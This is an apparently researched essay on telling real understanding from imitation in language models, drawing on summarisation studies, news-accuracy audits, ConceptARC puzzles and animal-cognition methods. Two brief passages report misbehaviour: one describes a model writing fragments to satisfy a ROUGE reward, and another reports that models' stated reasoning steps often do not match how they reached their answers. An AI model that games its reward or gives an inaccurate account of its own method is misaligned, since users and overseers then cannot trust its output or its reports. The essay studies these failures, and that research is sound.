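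One way to separate the two explanations is to change what the model is rewarded for. If a few examples of good summaries restore clear writing, the model probably still had most of what it needed, whereas a model without the concept should need much more training. Researchers can also ask the model which of two summaries is better. A model that writes fragments for a ROUGE reward but reliably picks the clear and faithful summary would have the concept without showing it in its own writing. Boysen and Berntson's chimpanzees similarly had an ability that they didn't show when they could see sweets.

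## Do today's models pick out what matters in a text?

Current models usually write clear, fluent summaries, but these can still be about the wrong things. Some critics think this is a constant risk because language models only shorten texts rather than summarise them.

### Shortening and summarising

In *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, the IT architect Gerben Wierda (2024) says that shortening a text is fundamentally different from summarising it. In his example, ChatGPT's summary of a policy paper left out the paper's central proposal. A blogger who recommended Wierda's post warned newsrooms that automatic summaries of their articles could also miss the most important points.

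Suppose a council publishes a 5,000-word report on its buses. About 4,800 words describe routes, costs and passenger numbers, and 200 words propose free travel for everyone under 18. A program that shortened every part by the same proportion to reach 100 words would use 96 words on the background and 4 on the proposal. Someone who had understood the report would begin with the proposal, because the background is there to support it.

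A model that worked like this would be using length as a heuristic for importance, which often works. Most of the notice about Mill Road concerns the closure and its effects, so shortening every part equally would produce a passable summary. If Wierda is right, summaries of texts like that should look fine, but summaries should go wrong when the main point takes up little space.

The computer scientist David Chisnall made a similar argument in 2024. He wrote that summarising means discarding whatever doesn't contribute to the overall point, and that nobody can judge that without understanding the material. He claimed that Microsoft's and Apple's email summary tools drop the signs that a message is a scam and keep the request to click on a link. A sender's odd address is only a few characters long, but it changes the meaning of the whole message. The web developer Laurie Voss, quoted by the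 programmer Simon Willison (2025), took nearly the opposite view and expected models to be very good at any task that turns a lot of text into less. Both were giving opinions, without measurements.

The proposal may also be missing for reasons other than length. ChatGPT may have favoured the start of the paper, or repeated what papers on the subject usually say. The instruction may have been at fault too, since a bare request for a summary doesn't tell the model who will read it or why. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A model that follows a vague instruction badly may still have recognised that the proposal mattered, whereas a model that goes only by length has not.

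### Does wide reading supply the context?

Scott Jenson, a user interface designer, also distinguished summarising from shortening in an August 2025 essay, which programmers quoted and debated in the Hacker News discussion *The Timmy Trap* (2025). He argued that a true summary "requires outside context and reference points", while shortening only reworks what is already in the text. One of the disputed summaries described a film as an exploration of free will disguised as science-fiction action, which nobody could get by cutting down the script. One reader objected that it was closer to a pretentious review than a summary, which is fair, because it leaves out what happens in the film.

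Jenson also wrote that models have a vast memory of nearly everything people have written. Another reader pointed out that this makes it odd to say they lack context. Jenson's defenders replied that he was using "context" in two senses. They argued that a model may have been trained on many facts about films without understanding how the things in them are related, so it could produce the line about free will only by shortening summaries that other people had written.

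An unpublished text is a good test of this defence. One participant had given a model a friend's film script, which could not have been in its training data, and got a surprisingly good summary. Others answered that every element of the script had probably appeared in training many times. They are probably right, but the same is true of a person who has seen a lot of films. A good summary also has to show correctly how the elements fit together in this script. A sceptic proposed a harder test, using a script with a clear but incoherent plot that resembles no existing film. He expected people to cope and models to do much worse, but did not report trying it.

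The anecdote is weak evidence that models summarise well, since it rests on one person's opinion of one summary. It is better evidence against a claim made in the same discussion, that models can only summarise what someone has already summarised.

A model's general knowledge can also interfere with summarising. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers questions about the EU using only its partners' articles. The team reports that accuracy was a bigger challenge than connecting the articles to the system, because the model had to rely on the articles and not on its general knowledge. A model trained on many texts about pensions or tariffs may fill in what people usually say about them. This would affect summaries of unusual proposals most, so it could explain Wierda's example as well as length does.

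The same project, ChatEurope, offers some evidence that better models omit less. The team started with the fastest model available and found that its answers lacked details from the articles. Switching to a slower, more capable model clearly improved the quality. The team gives no figures and is describing its own product, and a missing detail is a smaller fault than a missing main point. Still, if language models could only shorten text, it isn't obvious why a more capable one would be better at choosing what to keep.

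### Conclusions broader than the research

A summary can include a text's main point but misstate it by leaving out its limits. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts of scientific papers, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals.

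The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of these things:

- It described a whole category without a number or limit, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action, where a narrower conclusion would only report a result.

In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The paper's abstract also gave the two doses tested and reported no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It captured the main result but left out how long the trial lasted and what the drug was compared with.

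Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions. Six of the models summarised them in response to three prompts: a plain request, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
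| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The headline figures from this study are easy to misread because they are ratios of odds. Llama 3.3 70B's summaries had broad conclusions in 89 cases out of 100, compared with 20 out of 100 for the abstracts, which is about four and a half times as often. The paper reports a ratio of 39 because it compares the odds. Odds of 89 to 11 are about 8.1 and odds of 20 to 80 are 0.25, which gives a ratio of roughly 32, and the published ratio also adjusts for things like the prompt.

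Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions, while ChatGPT-4.5 did. But with the plain request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, so the two models were only just on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. The older Claude 2 produced 19, which supports the recommendation more clearly.

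### Noise or bias?

A model that dropped and added limits at random should narrow broad conclusions at about the same rate as it broadens narrow ones. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 narrow medical conclusions (60%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 broad ones (15%), which is a bias towards broadening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 (about 18%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 (15%), which looks much more like noise.

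The bias may come from the models rewriting cautious medical prose in the style of other scientific writing, since top medical journals commonly report results in the past tense. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 had broad conclusions, and subtracting the 20 medical ones leaves 88 among the hundred from general science journals. By the same subtraction, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of those hundred had 91 broad conclusions and GPT-3.5 Turbo's had 88. These two models left the general science conclusions about as broad as before and brought the medical conclusions closer to them. However, a general preference for broad claims would produce much the same numbers, because abstracts that are already broad leave little room for an increase.

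Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may learn to overgeneralise from their training text, since earlier research found that scientists often generalise beyond their evidence. They also suspect that training on human ratings contributes, because raters may prefer a confident, widely useful answer to one full of qualifications. This would help explain why the newer models in the study were mostly worse than the older ones. They see some support in ChatGPT-4.5, which overgeneralised less than most of the newer models and was available only as a preview. That is thin evidence, because a preview label is no guide to how much of this training a model has had.

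The instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they have not tested the idea. The demand for accuracy may also have led the models to state findings more firmly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same instruction lowered the number of broad conclusions from 31 to 24, so the effect was not common to all the models.

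Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses the next token, did help. At zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a level widely assumed to be close to ChatGPT's default. The models' most probable wording therefore kept the limits more often than the wording their users would usually see, which suggests that the models had not lost track of the limits altogether.

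Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers could add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would lower the scores, but it points to a weakness in the measure, because changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" is enough to make a conclusion count as broad. Many people would make that change without meaning anything by it. Leaving out the length of a drug trial is more serious. The researchers compared the summaries with the original text and did not judge whether the broader claims were true. That is reasonable for a summary, because a reader who asks what a paper claims should not get a larger claim.

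### How people do on the same measure

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with people using 100 medical research articles that experts had summarised for *Journal Watch*, published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise the same articles. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The models together had nearly five times the experts' odds of drawing a broad conclusion. The odds were about twice the experts' for GPT-4 Turbo when used through its programming interface, 17 times for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek.

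This comparison included no Claude models, so the models that did best on the abstracts were not compared with the experts. The experts also set a high standard, because they were writing about their own field for colleagues. A university press office seeking attention for its research might well do worse. Peters and Chin-Yee mention an earlier study in which models adapted to clinical texts wrote summaries that were preferable to people's for completeness and correctness. Both results can be true, because a summary can include everything important and still state it too broadly.

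Professional writers have been harsher. In Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, journalists rated ChatGPT's summaries from 1 to 5. The average was 2.26 for whether a summary could blend in with those in their own publication and 2.14 for whether it was compelling. Across both questions, they gave one 5 and thirty 1s. These scores show that the summaries were not good enough to publish, but not that they missed the point. The journalists were also judging a program that might take over some of their work.

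### What broadcasters found in news answers

The largest test of how AI handles news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added.

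The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue, which they define as something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Including smaller faults raises the figure to 81%.

The 45% combines several kinds of failure, though people often cite it as the rate at which AI gets the news wrong. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant issues in 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the other assistants exceeded 24%. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers.

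Journalists judged whether each answer gave a non-expert enough information, and enough of the relevant viewpoints, to understand it. This measure, called context, is the closest to picking out what matters, and the journalists found significant issues with it in 14% of answers.

An assistant that answers a news question also has to find suitable articles before it can summarise them, and if it finds old ones, even a perfect summary will be wrong. This probably explains one of the worst results. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The answer is a single number, so there is little to select, but the death toll kept changing. Poor selection is a more likely cause of the 40% rate for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", where a good answer has to weigh several views and say who holds them. The lowest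 rate was 9%, for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

In one answer, Gemini clearly failed to recognise what kind of text it was using. Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini treated a segment from a comedy programme, including a lewd joke, as reporting. The prompt had asked for Radio France sources, which may have pushed Gemini towards an unsuitable one, but a person with the same instruction would have noticed that the programme was satire.

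The assistants were improving. For the BBC's own questions and answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in a smaller test, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% compared with 3% in the first round, which fits Peters and Chin-Yee's suspicion that later training favours confident answers.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The closest thing to a 2026 round is a Polish replication. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish readership research organisation presented it in January, and that its results were similar to the international ones.

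These figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old. The broadcasters did not mark any human answers in the same way, so it is hard to say how a hurried journalist would have scored. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier test of news summaries in which the rate of misrepresentations ranged from 15% for GPT models, which would still be high for a newspaper, to 34% for Gemini.

### Do models agree with themselves?

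Peters and Chin-Yee had several models summarise the same texts again and found no significant change in how often the models overgeneralised. A person who has grasped a report's main point should give roughly the same account of it each time, but in this case the consistency means that asking again is unlikely to remove the fault.

Answers to factual questions are less stable. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report on the test by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber. But when asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the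 women's team won one.

One error in that test involved both arithmetic and summarising. On 4 August, Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is right, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Gemini had overlooked the dates the total covered, much as Llama omitted the limits of the dulaglutide trial.

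None of these tests directly measured whether a model ranks the points in a text as a reader would. A summary can score highly for context or keep its conclusion narrow and still omit a central proposal, if what remains is clear and properly qualified.

Evidence from inside a model could help here, but it would be harder to gather than for addition. Researchers who traced how a model computed 36 + 59 knew the answer was 95. With a policy paper, they would first have to agree on which sentence contains the main point, and then find internal activity that marks it as important. To confirm that the model uses this activity, they would also have to change it. For instance, they could strengthen it for the last sentence of the bridge notice and check whether the summary then opened with 1891.

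## Which tests can tell understanding from imitation?

A system that only imitates a task can give the same answers to ordinary questions as one that understands it. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask for something the two would probably do differently. Researchers have six main ways of doing this.

The most obvious test is to try new cases. Someone who understands addition can add longer numbers than any they have practised on, and someone who understands summarising can summarise a text even when its main point is in an unusual place. An imitator should do worse as the cases become less like those it was trained on.

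Testers can also put the same problem in another form. They might turn 478 + 356 into a word problem or a line of code, or rewrite the bridge notice as a conversation. A system with a single concept should do about equally well in every form it can read, while an imitator should do well only in forms it has practised.

One test is to change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, swapping the two numbers in a sum doesn't change the total, and renaming a road in a notice doesn't change the notice's main point. A system that only imitates understanding may still answer differently, because the new wording resembles different training examples.

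A tester can ask a system to explain a method, such as carrying in addition, and then to use it. A person who can explain carrying will usually carry correctly, but an imitator may have learned the explanation and the sums separately, so it could explain carrying well and still get the sums wrong.

A system's errors also help distinguish understanding from imitation. A system that has the method should make scattered errors that become rarer when it has more time, whereas an imitator's errors should recur wherever its shortcut departs from the task.

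The last test is causal intervention. If a model works out a carry, changing the activity that represents the carry should change the answer in every sum where the carry matters. If the model relies on separate tricks, the same change should affect only some of those sums.

Researchers have tried all six tests on arithmetic. They have done less with summarising, and a dash in the table means there is no well-known example.

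| Test | Arithmetic | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | Longer sums (Barman and colleagues; Mohsenvand) | News articles, after training on Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) |
| Another form | Invented symbols (Yan and colleagues); word problems and code (Naganna and colleagues) | – |
| Changes that shouldn't matter | Swapped numbers (Yan and colleagues) | Reworded requests (Peters and Chin-Yee) |
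| Explaining, then applying | Adding by a stated rule (Barman and colleagues) | – |
| Error patterns | Borderline carries (Bie and colleagues) | Broadened and narrowed conclusions (Peters and Chin-Yee) |
| Causal intervention | Swapping the circuit for one digit (Baeumel and colleagues) | – |

Most tests of summaries count errors without looking for their cause. The company Vectara measures how often models' summaries contain claims that the source doesn't support. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) cites Vectara's results for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which had error rates above 10%. Users can judge from these rates how carefully to check a summary, but they can't tell whether a model added a false claim because it misread the text or because it filled a gap with what such texts usually say.

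### Lessons from animal research

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who test language models should learn from psychologists who test animals. They propose five principles:

- Look for other explanations of a success, and design controls to test them.
- Vary the test materials.
- Study how the subject fails, as well as how often.
- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
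- Give the subject a fair chance, and allow for its limitations.

In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about particular displays instead of a general rule to pick the match. Pigeons trained on 24 pictures did something similar, but they switched to a general rule when the set was much larger, up to 768 pictures. So the variety of training can affect whether an animal memorises or generalises, and the same may be true of a neural network.

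Animal researchers often use the word "functional" to separate behaviour from mechanism. Adult meerkats give injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers call this functional teaching, a term that applies whether or not the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. We could likewise say that a chatbot functionally adds, but this wouldn't tell us how it does so.

Rane and colleagues tried out their principles on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested transitive inference, which is the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". *Position* reports these results:

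| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chains of letters | 100% |
| Animals, ranked by their real size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals, ranked in reverse | 78% |
| Words whose order the model had to learn from feedback | 40% |

The last version copies an experiment often used with animals. Rane and colleagues ranked seven words but at first showed GPT-4o only neighbouring pairs. They asked it to choose one word from each pair and told it whether it had chosen correctly. GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five attempts, but then did no better than chance on words it had never seen together, such as the second and the sixth. Rane and colleagues conclude that it has no general ability to make transitive inferences.

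The model did worse with the reversed animals than with random strings, which partly supports this conclusion. Its knowledge of real animals probably interfered with its reasoning from the stated premises. But people also find it harder to reason from premises they know to be false.

The failure to learn from feedback is weaker evidence, because feedback on separate pairs doesn't imply that there is a ranking. In rock, paper, scissors, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper doesn't beat scissors. Pigeons can pass tests like the one GPT-4o failed, and some psychologists explain their success by simple associations rather than reasoning. So neither passing nor failing such a test shows whether GPT-4o understood transitivity.

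Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes similar proposals in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture at an AI conference. She adds that researchers should repeat one another's experiments, publish negative results, and watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines.

Her main example begins with a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all of them then reached for the helper. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team replied in 2015 with new experiments that challenged this result. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories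 found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell says exchanges like this are rare in AI research. The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, the test that changed the numbers in school word problems, is one exception.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a pupil understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formally justify this practice in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, but argue that the justification doesn't carry over to models.

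They treat a person's grasp of a concept as a function f that says whether each possible example or definition is correct. The right function is f\*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if nobody could answer all of it correctly and still misunderstand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

A model has "Potemkin understanding" of a concept when it passes a test that would show a person understood the concept, but still gets the concept wrong. The term comes from the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An exam designed to catch people's misunderstandings is a reliable test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do.

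The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by deciding whether something was an example, producing an example of their own, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

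The published failure rates are 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no recognition questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate to make 1 equal to chance. The models got about 28% of those questions wrong. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects to the doubling and halves all three figures. But the researchers describe doubling only the first, so the models seem to have failed about 40% of the time when producing and editing examples.

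In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. In a test of this kind of inconsistency, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. In a broader test, in which models wrote new exam questions and marked their own answers, o3-mini's marks were wrong or inconsistent about a third of the time.

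Another objection in the LessWrong post is that no people took the test. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends on a claim about people, and students do memorise definitions that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by crediting a model with a concept only if it gives the definition and classifies several examples correctly. Performance on later tasks was only modestly better under this stricter requirement. But some of the tasks required more than understanding the concept. Rhyming depends on sounds that a model never hears, and the psychology examples came from 40 Reddit posts in which even experts might disagree about who was showing which bias.

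The results are good evidence that a model's definition of a concept reveals little about what the model can do with it, which makes sense because definitions are common in training text. They are weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts altogether, since the models still recognised examples about 72% of the time.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models, but other researchers have found similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares models' ability to identify what a character in a story knows or believes with their ability to use this to predict and judge behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model got 99.4% of the identification questions right but only 27.5% of the application questions. On another set, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at application than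 at identification. Better prompting partly closed the gap. Because the gap varies so much from test to test, it is hard to explain by one missing concept.

Models can also get answers right without being able to state the general rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites experiments in which they often did this with new examples. People do the same when they speak grammatically but can't state the rules of grammar.

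In mathematics, a demanding version of the test is to predict the answer someone will give if they repeat a mistake. A teacher who sees a student answer 26 to 52 − 38 can work out that the student is subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so will answer 33 to 61 − 34 instead of 27. *MalruleLib* (2026) found that models solved 65.7% of problems correctly but predicted a mistaken student's answer to a different kind of problem only 40.5% of the time. Seeing the student's steps raised this to 46.5%. A model can't pass by repeating correct mathematics from its training text, so success is impressive. Failure is harder to interpret, because developers train models to correct mistakes rather than continue them.

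### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also be right for a reason that won't hold in the next case. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

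People saw the grids as pictures, while the models received them as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right at its medium setting, and people got 73%. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

In one puzzle, where numbers stood for colours, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the second smallest of the numbers that appeared least often. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it would fail if the colours were numbered differently.

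The researchers accept that such rules aren't incorrect. The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because people never saw the number codes for the colours and so couldn't be misled by them. Even so, a model that uses these arbitrary codes to choose the middle colour has missed the point of the puzzle.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the results were nearly the reverse. The models solved only about 5% of them without other software, but they stated the intended rule much more often. They often misjudged the size of the grid, so they failed some puzzles whose rule they had grasped.

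Quanta Magazine discussed this work in a July 2026 article on whether AI reasoning is right for the wrong reasons. Mitchell told the magazine that the reasons behind an answer matter because people need to know when they can trust it. She also accepts that some useful systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, work in ways nobody can explain.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles of this type and tested newer open models on them. Each puzzle had ten test grids, because a model using an accidental rule is less likely to get all ten right. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If each grid had an independent 63% chance of success, a model would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. The best model therefore probably had a dependable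 rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others.

The models' internal activity was most similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the scenes looked very different. It was less similar for puzzles that shared a broader concept, such as inside and outside. These groupings suggest that the models have some general concepts, though not always the ones the designers had in mind. Showing that the models use these concepts would require an intervention, as it would after a successful probe.

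### What can mislead a tester

Models may have seen a test during training. Ivanova (2023), in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models*, describes a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". An early GPT-3.5 model correctly predicted that a character who saw only the label would expect chocolate. But when another researcher made the bag transparent, the model often still predicted that the character would be fooled. With controls like this, its score fell from 90% to 35%. GPT-4 later scored 90% even with the controls, but by then the stories and the criticisms had been widely discussed online, so it may have learned from them. Random sums and unpublished texts avoid this problem.

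Models can use clues in a question's wording to get the answer right. Ivanova also discusses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too small" and the same sentence with "large", where the model has to say what "it" refers to. By 2020, models got more than 90% of such questions right. But they beat chance even when researchers deleted the first half of the sentence, which should have made the question impossible, so they were partly relying on which words usually go together.

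The same habit can make a capable model fail. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions like whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Models averaged about 40% on questions of this type, apparently because they gave the answer that is usually sensible, such as walking when the trip is short. The models have the information that a car wash needs a car, but they don't always use it.

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn against giving animals and machines too much credit or too little. Their example of too much is the horse Clever Hans, but researchers gave dogs too little credit in early experiments. They put a treat in a container, moved it behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to look behind the screen, so the researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden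 objects. Researchers later found that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

For language models, Voudouris and colleagues compare this with the way numbers are split into tokens. A model that receives 100100100 + 999999 in chunks may fail because it has trouble lining up the digits. Testers can check for this by putting spaces between the digits, which leaves the sum unchanged.

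Instructions can also make a test unfair. Ivanova argues that models should get practice questions and feedback if people do. For summaries, testers should at least tell the model who the reader is and what the reader needs to know.

A model's account of its own method may be wrong. Quanta reports a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answer. In another experiment, replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make the model worse at a formal reasoning task.

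Beger and colleagues trust the rules that models stated for ConceptARC tasks because more than 90% of the rules they checked matched the grids the models produced. But a model may state a rule that fits its answer without having used that rule to produce it. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer of 95 by saying it had carried the one, which fits the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues had traced a different method.

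### Two texts that differ in one sentence

A better test of summarising would use pairs of texts in which a single sentence reverses the main point. Here is the first version of one:

The council banned cars from Mill Road for six months to see whether buses there would run on time. Before the trial, 61% were punctual, and during it 78% were. On Park Street, across town, where cars were still allowed, 62% of buses were punctual before the trial and 61% during it. Some Mill Road shopkeepers said they had lost customers, while cyclists welcomed the quieter road. The council will vote in May on whether to make the ban permanent.

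The second version is identical except that 79% of the Park Street buses were punctual during the trial. In the first version, punctuality improved only where the council had banned cars, so the ban seems to have worked. In the second, it improved just as much on a street that still had cars, so the ban probably made little difference.

The tester asks the model to tell a councillor in one sentence what the trial showed. A model that only shortens the text might write, for both versions, that punctuality on Mill Road rose from 61% to 78%. This is true, but for the second version it misleads the councillor. A model that relates the parts of the text to one another should give opposite conclusions for the two versions.

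Someone who hasn't seen the text should mark the summary, because they can't fill in what it leaves out. They should use the summary to answer one question: did the ban make the buses more punctual?

The model should get credit only when it gets both versions right. Ivanova describes researchers who proposed the same rule for sentence pairs like the one about the trophy. A model that always reported a success would get half of the texts right but none of the pairs. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the pairs right on average, and its chance of getting at least 20 out of 40 right would be about one in 1,700.

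Several controls would help to rule out shortcuts:

- Leave out the Park Street sentence. If the model still says that the ban worked, that is its default, and its success on the first version means little.
- Change a detail that doesn't matter, such as the month of the vote. The conclusion should stay the same.
- Move the important sentence to the beginning or the end.
- Use different kinds of reversal in different pairs, such as a date that makes the figures obsolete or a line that reveals the article to be satire. Otherwise the model might pass just by looking for a comparison group.

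Getting most pairs right across all these kinds of reversal, while ignoring the changes that don't matter, would be evidence that a model understands. Writing the same conclusion for both versions, or doing well only when the important sentence came first, would be evidence against understanding. A summary that mentions Park Street without including why it matters would suggest that the model picked out the sentence but didn't connect it to the rest.

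If a model fails, the tester should ask it directly whether the ban worked. A correct answer would suggest that the model understood the point but left it out of the summary, which is a failure of performance. People should take the same test, because a hurried reader could easily miss the Park Street figures too.

These pairs would also let researchers use causal intervention to test summaries. The two versions differ by only one number, so researchers could run an open model on the second version and replace its activity at that number with its activity from the first. If the model then wrote that the ban had worked, its conclusion would depend on the Park Street figure. They could also ask for a summary of what shopkeepers and cyclists thought, which the same replacement should not affect.

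## Must understanding work as it does in people?

A model could pass all these tests and still reach its answers in a way that no person does. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, a method nobody learns at school. But people often don't add the way they learned at school either, so that alone is not a good reason to dismiss the method.

### How children add

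In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists widely accepted that children in their first years of school add small numbers by a single method. To add 3 and 6, the child starts from the larger number and counts "6, 7, 8, 9". Children took longer as the smaller number increased, as this account predicts.

Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, reports that the old account, in which children add by counting on from the larger number, is wrong. He timed children's answers and asked how they had reached them. The children described five methods, and most used at least three. They counted on from the larger number in only 36% of the sums. The old account predicted their times very well on those sums and badly on the rest. Earlier researchers had averaged over all the sums, which made it look as if every child used one method. Researchers who study neural networks also average over many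 sums, so they could make the same mistake.

Siegler also built a computer simulation of how children choose a method. It links each sum to several answers with different strengths, so 5 + 3 is linked to 6, 7 and 9 as well as 8. When the simulation tries to recall an answer, it picks one at random, favouring the stronger links, and gives that answer only if its link is strong enough. Otherwise it chooses again, and may count instead. A language model also spreads its probability over many possible answers, but it has no slower method to fall back on if it has to reply immediately.

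Adults mix methods too. Someone adding 12 and 46 mentally might add the columns separately, or add 10 to 46 and then add 2, and the same person might write down a longer sum. Psychologists describe children's progress as overlapping waves. According to Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model*, children of any age use several methods and rely more on the advanced ones as they get older.

If using a mixture of methods ruled out understanding, few of these children would understand addition. A critic can answer that the children's mixture is of a different kind, because counting on from the larger number solves any sum if the child has enough patience, while a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 gives no answer by itself. But the parts of column addition are incomplete too. Neither the table of single-digit sums nor the rule for carrying can add 478 and 356 by itself, yet combined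 they can add any whole numbers. The important question is therefore whether a model's partial rules also combine into a general method.

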